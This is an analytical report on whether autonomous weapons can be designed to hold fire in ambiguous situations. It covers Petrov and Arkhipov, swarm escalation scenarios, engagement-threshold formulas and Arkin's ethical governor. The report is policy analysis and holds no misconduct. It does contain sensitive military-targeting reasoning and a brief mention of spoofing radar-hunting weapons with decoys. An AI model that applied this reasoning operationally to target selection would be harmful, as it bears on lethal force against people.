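# Can autonomous weapons be made cautious in ambiguous situations, and would competition let them stay so?

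## What is an autonomous weapon, and what makes a situation ambiguous?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how such a weapon works. After a person launches it or switches it on, it strikes when its sensor readings match a stored "target profile", a general description of the sort of thing to hit. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know which one it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

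The definition of an autonomous weapon is still in dispute. The ICRC (2026) has urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition in a UN expert group's draft report, while Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. One difficulty is that weapons have long been able to steer themselves. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out in a talk at the Carnegie Council that a German torpedo of the Second World War could already home in on the sound of a ship's propellers. But a person had chosen the ship, and the torpedo had little room to find another. In this report, a weapon counts as autonomous when it searches a wide area for targets that nobody has chosen beforehand. An ICRC expert told Al-Monitor (2026) that armies already use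 such weapons in battle.

### The human and the loop

People who write about control over weapons use "the loop" to mean the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. Scharre's example is the Guardium, an Israeli robotic vehicle that patrolled the Gaza border with a machine gun. The vehicle may drive itself, but Israel has said that a person controls whether the gun fires. The Guardium is therefore not an autonomous weapon by the definition above.

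With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles, works this way in its "full-auto" mode. Most of the time the crew decides what to shoot. In wartime, when more missiles may arrive than people can deal with, the crew can switch modes, and the gun then fires at anything with a certain speed, altitude and radar signature. (The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have similar modes.)

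A human is *out of* the loop when no person can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is active. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, can circle for up to two and a half hours, search over hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars, and attack those it finds. The person who launches it only needs to believe that there are probably radars in the area.

A weapon can change from one of these arrangements to another. The Phalanx's crew does this with a switch, and an enemy can force the change on any remotely supervised machine by jamming its radio link, as Russia did to American drones in Syria. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a machine that loses its link will fly home, take pictures, strike targets from a list, or attack whatever it finds, and that decision partly determines how cautious the weapon is.

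### Three kinds of ambiguity

A situation is ambiguous when the signs could mean either an attack or something harmless, or when the other side's intent is unclear. Both kinds occurred in 1983.

On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. According to RFE/RL, the Soviets said they had mistaken it for a military plane. If that is true, the doubt was about *what the aircraft was*. Better sensors, a closer look or more time can in principle settle this kind of doubt.

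Two months later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise so realistic that the Kremlin misread it as a possible prelude to nuclear attack, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). The Kremlin could tell that these were NATO forces but not what NATO intended. A sharper picture of the same forces would not have removed that doubt, because preparations for an exercise and for a war can look alike from outside.

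Doubt can also remain when both of those matters are clear. Scharre recounts how China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. After the United States protested, China returned it and said that a low-level person had acted without authority. Suppose the drone had been armed, and had correctly identified the Chinese vessel and inferred that the crew meant to take it. It would still have been unclear *what a response would mean politically*, because Beijing and the world might have treated a shot as a guard defending property or as the opening of a war. Commanders regularly leave this problem to people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre gave the typical order as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." Nobody can say precisely what that order requires, so the person who receives it has to work it out on the spot.

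### False alarms, misses and escalation

A weapon can make two kinds of error in an ambiguous situation. It can treat a harmless contact as an attack, which is a false alarm, or treat an attack as harmless, which is a miss. With a given set of sensors, making one error rarer tends to make the other more common. The engagement threshold sets the balance between them. The weapon fires when the probability that a contact is hostile is above this threshold.

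A weapon that fires only when it is at least 90 per cent sure of an attack will hold fire against a contact that it rates at 80 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, eight of every ten such contacts will be real attacks, and the weapon will let all eight through in order to spare the other two. This is the drawback of a cautious setting, which makes a weapon hold fire, wait or ask in doubtful cases. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The harm from a false alarm can extend far beyond the people it kills, because the other side may shoot back. This is escalation, a move from peace to fighting or from one level of violence to a higher one. The danger also varies with political conditions. RAND notes that analysts generally assume nuclear use, including accidental use, is more likely in a crisis or a conventional war, partly because leaders are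 then readier to believe the worst.

A threshold deals only with the probability that a contact is hostile. In the case of the seized drone, that probability was close to one, but shooting might still have been a terrible mistake.

### The Petrov incident

The standard example of a person who held back is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre south of Moscow that received data from the early-warning satellites. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes' warning. The satellites detected the heat of rocket engines over the American missile fields, and the Soviets hoped they would extend the warning to about 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm,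 nuclear danger*). The satellite system, Oko ("eye"), had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Petrov knew the system well. He told the Danish journalist Libak that he worked in the analysis department, had written the instructions for the technical staff, and was standing in for a friend that night (*Nuclear War*, 2004).

A siren went off, and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Petrov rang the superior on duty, who could already see the same alert and told him to stay calm and do his job. Petrov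 told Libak that he and his crew had eight to ten minutes to judge whether the alert was real.

Some of Petrov's doubts came from the data. Operators could check the satellite image as well as the computer's assessment. A real launch would appear in the image as a bright, growing tail, and they saw none. Petrov had also noticed that the line between day and night was crossing the United States just as the satellite came into position, which might have upset its calculations. Other operators told him they had registered no missiles, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ground radars could not have seen a real attack so early.

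The rest came from outside the data. Petrov had learned to expect an American first strike on a massive scale, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He thought the Americans were militant but not suicidal, and they had no shield against retaliation. He knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Even the strength of the alert bothered him, because the signal had passed 28 or 29 separate checks and he was not sure that was possible under the circumstances. Much of this is reasoning about intent, which Petrov used to answer a question about identity, namely whether the missiles were there at all, and he concluded that they probably were not.

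Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, but he was not sure and later put the odds at 50-50. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion. The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and his co-authors worked out that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but near the equinox it had the opposite effect. A Soviet commission reportedly blamed the software's handling of difficult lighting, and it reprimanded Petrov for gaps in the logbook.

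Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles on warning alone. The popular account, in which only Petrov stood between a faulty computer and a nuclear war, assumes that it was. Petr Topychkanov, in a chapter of the collection edited by Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, describes launch on warning as the main principle of the Soviet posture, but notes that the launch decision was never Petrov's to make. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of retaliation after an attack. On his account, the alarm went up the chain automatically, whatever Petrov did, and the General Staff received such alarms fairly regularly. At most, it could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have opened the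 channels for a launch order without giving one. The order itself would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House accordingly credits Petrov only with calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it follows the procedure step by step, although he concedes that documents are scarce and that much of his account comes from memoirs and interviews. He also has evidence against Petrov's belief that any other officer would have raised the alarm. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces. One centre obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and did nothing.

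None of this makes Petrov's judgement less sound, and he could not have known how the night would end if he had confirmed the attack. But it makes the incident an example of caution in the military posture around him as well as in the man himself. The posture could be cautious because its planners had decided what losses they could accept. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Forces with that expectation are under little use-or-lose pressure, which is the incentive to fire first because waiting may mean losing the weapon or what it protects.

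### What caution can cost

Petrov was risking minutes of warning. An autonomous weapon that holds fire may put quite different things at risk, and it matters which.

The least serious loss that restraint can lead to is the loss of the machine itself. The Sea Hunter, a US Navy ship that can trail submarines with nobody on board, costs about $20 million. If a foreign crew tries to board it, the navy can let them take it and complain afterwards, as it did with the underwater drone. That would be expensive and embarrassing, but nobody would die, so in this respect it is easier to show restraint with an uncrewed ship than with a crewed one.

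Waiting is more dangerous when the weapon guards people. A Phalanx that waits for a clearer signal from a fast, low contact endangers the ship and its sailors if the contact is hostile.

Holding fire could also lose a battle or a war. Scharre asks what a stealth drone should do if it has lost its radio link and comes across a mobile missile launcher in North Korea. If the drone flies on, it comes to no harm, and there may be no friendly soldiers within a hundred kilometres, so any loss would occur where the missile lands. A promise that a weapon will "accept a loss" to avoid escalation therefore means very little unless it specifies the loss.

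This raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether engineers can build a weapon that recognises ambiguous situations and holds back in them, with drawbacks its owners have chosen to accept. That depends on sensors, software and supervisors. The second is whether armed forces would keep such a setting switched on against a rival whose weapons hold back less, which depends on what they stand to gain or lose by it. A navy could have a cautious mode that works and still turn it off in the first week of a war, or it could want one and find that nobody knows how to build it.

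## Why is it said that a machine will not accept a loss to avoid escalation?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often expect them to be more patient than soldiers, because a machine has no fear or instinct to save itself and so could let the other side shoot first. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who both want these weapons banned, mention this hope in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) but expect nearly the opposite. The case for their view is that the owner, who wants the drones to survive, decides how they will behave. The owner makes that decision long before the crisis and has to plan for losing the whole fleet in a few seconds. More recently, Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list unanticipated escalation among the new risks of weapons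 that use AI for targeting.

### Two swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer imagine two countries in a political crisis so severe that each believes war could break out. Each has sent out a swarm, a large group of drones that coordinate with one another. The swarms are close together, but neither has fired yet.

*Speed kills!*, an earlier and shorter version of the scenario by the same two writers, supposes that a coordinated attack by one swarm could wipe out the other within the seconds a missile takes to cross the distance between them. A person who had to approve the reply might need a few seconds for the radio link alone, and minutes to think, so the owners leave people out of the decision. Altmann, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), expects them to program their weapons to shoot back at the first indication of an attack, because a short wait could mean losing the weapons before they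 had launched anything. This use-or-lose pressure affects the people who write the software as well as those on duty in the crisis.

Then sunlight glints off something, and one swarm's software classifies the glint as a rocket flame. (A sudden move by the other swarm or a malfunction would have the same effect.) The software has a split second to evade or counter-attack, and it counter-attacks. The other swarm is now under attack, so its software returns fire, exactly as its designers intended. The first swarm's software treats this as confirmation that the original attack was real.

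Each side can test its own swarm, but rivals do not share their software, so nobody can test how the two would interact. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the outcome of an encounter is unpredictable and could turn a crisis into a war, or a limited war into a larger one.

The scenario gives more reason to expect the first shots than a war, because people can decide what to do once the first exchange is over. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that they may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate act. In 1988 the Aegis system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* wrongly identified an Iranian airliner as a fighter, and the crew shot it down, killing 290 people. Washington called it an accident, but Ayatollah Khomeini called it a massacre and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory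 Self-Defense* (2020), points out that a government looking for a way out can blame a technical glitch and back down without seeming weak.

### How much time there is to check

Altmann and Sauer contrast the swarms with Cold War false alarms, such as Petrov's and one caused by a training tape fed into an early-warning system. In every case people checked again and held back. They could do so because bombers and cruise missiles would have taken hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes, and because Washington and Moscow had a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

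Leys opens with a case from that crisis. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had not heard from Moscow for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and the officers thought the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and permission to use them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent, which under Soviet rules was enough to prevent the launch. Arkhipov risked the submarine on his own reading of the situation, though he was not knowingly giving it up, because like Petrov he doubted that the attack was real. The officers also had time to disagree about what was happening.

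A good objection to the swarm scenario also concerns time. In many fights the speed of the weapons sets the pace, so faster decisions gain very little. If a missile needs half an hour to arrive, a computer that decides in a millisecond is hardly better off than a person who takes ten minutes. Replying sooner helps only if it saves forces that the missile would otherwise destroy, or makes the retaliation more effective. Otherwise it is sensible to wait for other sensors to confirm the alarm, and automation could speed up those checks. Scharre has said that a physical "flash war", one that machines start and escalate before anyone can step in, is "probably not that plausible". He can imagine an American and a Chinese robot shooting at each other over a seized drone, but physics would slow the exchange enough for people to begin to react. He is more worried about cyberspace, where thousands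 of interactions could happen within milliseconds.

This objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute the example of the two swarms. A missile travelling one kilometre per second takes ten seconds to cross ten kilometres and more than three minutes to cross 200. The time people have to think therefore depends on how close the two sides' weapons are, which commanders can change. Laser weapons and cyberattacks have practically no flight time. A fast clash could also start a slower one. If a cyberattack accidentally spread into the computers that control nuclear forces, their owner might mistake it for preparation for a first strike. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) accordingly counts early-warning and decision-support systems, as well as weapons, among the uses of AI that could endanger nuclear stability.

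### The flash crash

Altmann and Sauer cite an example from commerce as evidence that competing programs can run out of control. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in, and nobody bought the book.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more harm. A fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index) in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-frequency trading programs passed contracts rapidly back and forth and made the fall steeper. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton put the drop in the Dow Jones index at more than 9 per cent in five minutes, and add that human investors made matters worse by selling too.

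At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The pause worked even though nobody had corrected the fund manager's program, which had started the trouble and went on selling for another six minutes.

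It worked because the exchange could halt trading in the contract for everyone at once. No one has that power over two hostile armed forces. As Scharre put it, "There is no referee to call time-out in war." Brown, Gould and Hamilton would like a treaty to put circuit breakers into the weapons of all sides, though they admit that an aggressor might reach its goals without tripping them. A navy could build a pause into its own swarm without a treaty, but only that swarm would stop shooting, so the pause would carry the same risk of loss as any other cautious setting.

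The crash is good evidence that programs can jointly produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in war. Small crashes and interventions occur daily in the markets, as Altmann and Sauer note, so regulators have had many failures to learn from. Leys knew of no "flash crash" between autonomous weapons as of 2020, and Altmann was still calling for research on how two fleets of them would interact.

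### Geese, tricks and judgment

False alarms can happen without a rival swarm. Leys recalls that in the mid-1950s an American early-warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times. In peacetime, a battery on a disputed border that made the same mistake about a neighbour's routine patrol could start a war.

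An enemy could also cause the error on purpose. In Leys's example, Hamas could put a targeting radar on the roof of a school and let the Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars, fire the first shot. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight could try something similar. This makes it hard to settle the matter with trials, because a low rate of false alarms on a test range is weak evidence of how the weapon will behave when someone is looking for inputs that fool it.

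Other critics think that the machine's main handicap is its lack of judgment. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place and answers that it would have done "whatever it was programmed to do, without ever understanding the consequences". Such a machine might or might not have reported an attack, though people sometimes take Scharre to mean that it would have. A program that required confirmation from ground radar would have waited, while one that passed on every alert with the highest reliability rating would have reported an attack. The outcome would have depended on whether somebody had thought of the case beforehand.

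Scharre was once with an Army Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop in Afghanistan when a girl of five or six, with a couple of goats, walked in a circle around them. They later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio, and Taliban fighters soon arrived. When the team discussed what to do if this happened again, nobody suggested shooting the child, though Scharre thinks the laws of war would have allowed it. He says a machine programmed to follow those laws would have killed her. This is slightly overstated, because the law would have permitted the shot without requiring it, and programmers can write stricter rules. But they would be unlikely to foresee a case like this one.

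*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that a person must keep the decision to kill in close combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. Ramos draws this lesson from a mistake made in August 2009, while leading a Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

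The story does not support the lesson very well. Human judgment failed that day, when every source of information was misleading, and Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. The argument is also limited in scope, since Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors. Two swarms might meet in just those places, so even if Ramos is right about streets and villages, that does not answer Altmann and Sauer.

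### What would have to be true

"A machine will not accept a loss" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that a machine will not accept a loss to avoid escalation can mean that nobody can write a workable rule that makes a weapon hold fire at its own risk. The swarm scenario gives owners a reason not to want such a rule, but it does not show that the rule cannot be written. Leys proposes one, under which a swarm in a crisis should take the first hit before firing, unless human life is in danger. Suppose a swarm patrolling a disputed border detects that a missile battery's radar has locked on to it, and calculates that the missile will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of its drones. The swarm may dodge, but it may not shoot at the missile or the launcher until the missile has exploded. Leys considers this a small loss, because a swarm can keep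 operating without some of its drones.

Leys disagrees with Altmann and Sauer about how much of a swarm would survive a first strike. If the strike destroys only a tenth of the swarm, the rest can wait and still reply, but if it destroys the whole swarm, waiting means giving up any chance to reply. Neither side offers a simulation or a trial to settle this, and the answer probably varies with the range and the weapons. Either way, a rule telling the swarm to wait looks possible to write, though whether a machine could apply it reliably is a separate question.

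The claim can also mean that *the rule can be written, but not well*, because the stakes depend on politics. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *L* the loss from failing to shoot at a real attacker, and *F* the harm from shooting at a harmless contact, including any retaliation. If shooting at a real attacker prevents the loss, shooting is the better bet when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). If *F* is nine times *L*, the engagement threshold should be 90 per cent, and if *F* is 99 times *L*, it should be 99 per cent. Once a war is under way and the two harms are about equal, the threshold falls to about 50 per cent.

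The weapon's sensors can help estimate *p*, but they cannot measure *F*, which depends on who the other side is, what its leaders have threatened, and whether they would believe an apology. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) argues more generally that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, while war may offer little of either. Judgment here means working out which action best fits one's goals and values, according to Georgia Tech's account of the work.

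The claim holds only if the political stakes change faster than people can update the weapon's threshold, or depend on things that nobody can put into a setting. Leys offers a partial remedy for the first problem. Even after an enemy had destroyed its satellites, a navy could use very-low-frequency radio to tell its robotic submarines whether a war was still going on. If the submarines received no signal for a set period, say 72 hours, they would return to a defensive posture. That would prevent a repeat of the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 after their governments had signed a peace treaty. But the signal would convey only whether there is a war, and the hard question in a crisis is what would start one.

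Leys's exception for human life raises the second problem, because it might have allowed a weapon to shoot the girl with the goats, who was a danger to people. By contrast, a swarm with no soldiers nearby could safely ignore a child who seemed to be pointing a rocket launcher at it.

Finally, the claim can mean that a cautious rule can be written, but nobody will keep it. The swarm scenario best supports this reading. It requires commanders to believe that holding fire will leave them worse off than shooting, even after they have counted the risk of an unwanted war. The first blow must also do so much damage that they could not wait for it and then switch to a bolder setting. Leys hopes that governments will adopt cautious rules out of self-interest, since wars are expensive, but concedes that condemnation from the Red Cross will have limited influence on a government that thinks it would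 gain by breaking them.

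## Can a rule for holding fire be written into a weapon?

A weapon can compare *p* × *L* with (1 − *p*) × *F*, as above, to determine whether an attack is likely enough to justify a shot. In cases like the seized underwater drone, where the threat is real but a shot could start a war, the rule must also include the harm such a war would do.

The letters *p* and *L* mean what they did before, and *E* replaces *F* as the harm from firing on a harmless contact. A new term, *X*, is the harm from the escalation that follows when the weapon fires on a real attacker. Assume for now that a shot at a real attacker always prevents the loss.

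If the weapon holds fire, its owner loses *L* when the contact is hostile and nothing when it is harmless, which averages out at *pL*. If the weapon fires, the owner pays *X* when the contact is hostile and *E* when it is harmless, which averages out at *pX* + (1 − *p*)*E*. Firing is the cheaper choice only if

*p*(*L* − *X*) > (1 − *p*)*E*

As long as *L* is greater than *X*, this means that the weapon should fire when *p* is above

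*E* / (*E* + *L* − *X*)

which is the engagement threshold. If *X* is at least as large as *L*, the left side of the inequality can never rise above zero, so the weapon never fires, however certain it is of an attack.

| Situation | *E* | *L* | *X* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Expendable machine | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Machine guarding a ship | 9 | 30 | 0 | 0.23 |
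| The same ship in a crisis | 9 | 30 | 20 | 0.47 |
| The same ship in a worse crisis | 9 | 30 | 29 | 0.90 |
| The same ship when a shot would cost as much as losing it | 9 | 30 | 30 | Never fires |

With the same sensors and software, the expendable machine holds fire until a contact is 99 per cent likely to be hostile, while the one guarding the ship fires at contacts that are probably harmless. A contact with a 0.25 probability of being hostile is three times as likely to be harmless, but if it is a missile, the ship may sink. The last three rows add the danger that even a justified shot will widen the fighting. For the underwater drone, with *L* at 0.1, a small risk of war rules out shooting altogether. Leys's rule that a swarm must take the first hit unless human life is in danger works the same way, since it in effect sets *X* above *L* for drones and below *L* for people.

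Weapons also miss. If a shot stops a real attacker only half the time, firing saves only half of *L* on average, and the threshold in the starting case rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. By this reckoning, an unreliable weapon should hold fire more often than a reliable one, although its crew may want to shoot early to leave time for a second try.

So a programmer can make a weapon accept a loss with a few lines of code. Choosing the numbers and keeping them accurate is harder. A ship's captain probably has a fair idea of *L*, but a diplomat may be a better judge of *E* and *X*, and both may change while the weapon is in the air. An officer who answers for the ship has reason to enter a high *L*, while a foreign minister has reason to prefer a high *X*. Their disagreement matters most in a bad crisis. In the table, raising *X* from 20 to 29 nearly doubles the threshold, and one more step stops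 the weapon from firing at all, yet nobody can estimate the harm from a war that precisely.

It is also unclear how free the weapon's operators will be to correct a bad number. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a US Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a rule that operators of autonomous weapons must keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any resort to force. Without that rule, more depends on the settings entered before launch.

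### Arkin's case for expendable machines

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the standard argument that machines could show more restraint than soldiers. An armed robot does not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and a commander can sacrifice it without reservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway has a rifle may have to shoot to stay alive, but a robot can wait to find out, even if that means being shot. Arkin adds that armies already teach soldiers to take risks for the sake of civilians, but some soldiers find this hard to do.

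In the formula, this is the case where *L* is 0.1. Arkin has other reasons for optimism, such as better sensors and the absence of anger. A robot also need not share people's habit of forcing new information to fit what they already believe, which Arkin mentions as a suspected cause of the *Vincennes* shootdown. But of these reasons, expendability bears most directly on accepting a loss.

A rule for holding fire works best for a single machine. Suppose one strike could destroy a thousand drones, each worth 0.1, before they could fire back. If the swarm holds fire against a real attack, its owner loses 100, and the threshold for firing falls to about 0.08. The drones have no wish to survive, but their owner wants the swarm to survive, as Altmann and Sauer expected.

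Arkin's goal is also narrower than avoiding war. Arkin wants robots to protect civilians by following the laws of war better than soldiers do, "without mission performance erosion". That condition is hard to reconcile with the argument about self-sacrifice. A robot that waits for 99 per cent certainty will let some real attackers go, and its commander will count those as failures of the mission. Better sensors could make such cases rarer, but where doubt remains, somebody still has to accept that some attackers will get away.

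### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech turned part of the idea into software called the ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. When another part of the robot proposes using lethal force, the governor must approve the proposal before the hardware can carry it out. An abstract quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics* describes three other parts of the full design that support this check. One builds ethical limits into the robot's ordinary behaviour, another uses something like emotion to change its conduct after a wrongful act, and a third advises the operators about who is responsible.

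The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Every identification comes with a measure of certainty, and the robot may attack only if that measure clears a threshold that people set before the mission. Otherwise it holds fire, and it could manoeuvre for a better look. This is an engagement threshold in the sense used here, although the design doesn't specify how to choose the number.

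The governor then checks two stores of rules. The long-term store holds the laws of war and can be changed only with two people's permission. The short-term store holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation, and each has an on-off switch, a description people can read, and a version in formal logic. For instance, the rule protecting cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a landmark.

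The governor's default is not to fire. It first checks for prohibitions and blocks the attack if any applies. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless it finds at least one obligation. The robot therefore won't attack a lawful target that nobody has ordered it to attack.

When the rules do allow an attack, another component estimates the damage. It tries different weapons and release points to find the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It then looks up how much harm is acceptable in a table that ranks the target's importance from one to five. The table allows no harm to bystanders for the least important targets and a great deal for the most important. The designers made up these values for the demonstration. The last component is a gate that keeps the weapons from firing if the attack isn't permitted. When that happens, the governor reports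 which rule stopped the attack to the operator and the robot's planning software.

The team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The drone was obliged to attack convoys, so the governor searched until it found a point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings. It approved the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

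These tests show that software can apply written rules and refuse a shot, but both started from the assumption that the drone had identified the enemy correctly. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet international standards.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would never have chosen to fire on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in 2015. That is plausible if somebody had entered the hospital's coordinates or the drone could recognise a protective emblem. Even then, a human operator could have overridden the drone's refusal.

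The governor does not account for *X*. Its prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a shot that starts a war may violate neither. An armed force could add a prohibition, for example against firing on the ships of a country with which it is at peace unless they have fired first. This would have the same effect as setting *X* above *L*, but an all-or-nothing prohibition cannot reflect how great the danger of escalation is. The governor will also enforce aggressive orders. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* concedes that other militaries could make "fire" the default.

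### Heller on human error

In *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps calm. He thinks real soldiers compare less favorably with machines.

Much of the evidence that Heller collects concerns people whose threshold for shooting shifts when it shouldn't. Joshua Correll and colleagues had participants decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones and wallets. Participants needed less certainty that a man was armed if he was Black. Katherine Gamble and colleagues found that infantry on a realistic shooting course fired at more targets, both friend and foe, under high stress. They attributed this to self-preservation, which Arkin's robots would lack. In a Norwegian experiment,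 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.

A machine's firing threshold stays where someone set it. Heller quotes a typical rule, from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, under which a weapon fires if a camera image matches one in its database with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise keeps searching. If *X* is zero, that threshold implies that a wrongful shot is 19 times as bad as a missed attacker, whether or not the programmer thought of it that way. Heller argues that the programmer at least had time to think, because people who program and activate weapons make their choices in "the cooler moments before combat begins", when they can sleep and consult colleagues and no one is shooting at them. Heller also expects that a machine facing a possibly false surrender would almost certainly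 wait longer than a soldier before firing, because it has no instinct to save itself.

This argument is strong for infantry but weaker for crises. The experiments mostly tested people who had seconds to decide or who were exhausted or afraid. Petrov had minutes, and Arkhipov had other officers to argue with. Calm planning does not guarantee restraint either. The owners of Altmann and Sauer's two swarms also decide in advance, with time to think, and they choose instant retaliation. A badly chosen number also goes into every copy of the weapon, whereas a soldier's bad judgment may stay with that soldier. Heller accepts that no autonomous weapon will hesitate once a person matches its target description.

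### Intent and context

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, doubts that anyone can write the rules well enough. In *Making the Case* (2016), it argues that telling a fighter from a civilian often means judging intent from tone of voice, facial expression or posture. It adds that no programmer could allow for "the infinite number of unforeseeable contingencies" a weapon may meet.

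The group's best-known example is a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might see two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that the law usually depends on what people do and seldom on what they intend. A camera can recognise a uniform, a white flag, raised hands, and a toy gun that looks like a toy. But Heller grants that if the guns look real and the mother never shouts a word like "toy", a person would understand the scene better than a machine. Heller adds that a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend killed may well shoot the children if they are fifteen.

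The example is hard only because a soldier is at risk. By Arkin's argument, a robot on its own can let the children come closer, because at worst it will be destroyed. It doesn't need to understand the mother, though both sides treat the example as a test of who reads her face better.

The objection about unforeseeable situations also has a partial answer. If a weapon holds fire by default, programmers have to list only the conditions under which it may shoot, not every harmless thing in the world. It will then hold fire in any situation they didn't foresee, unless something harmless appears to meet those conditions, as when the swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The machine's presence can make such accidents more likely. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), discussing police use, points out that people may not know how to behave in front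 of an armed robot, and that it could mistake their fear for a threat.

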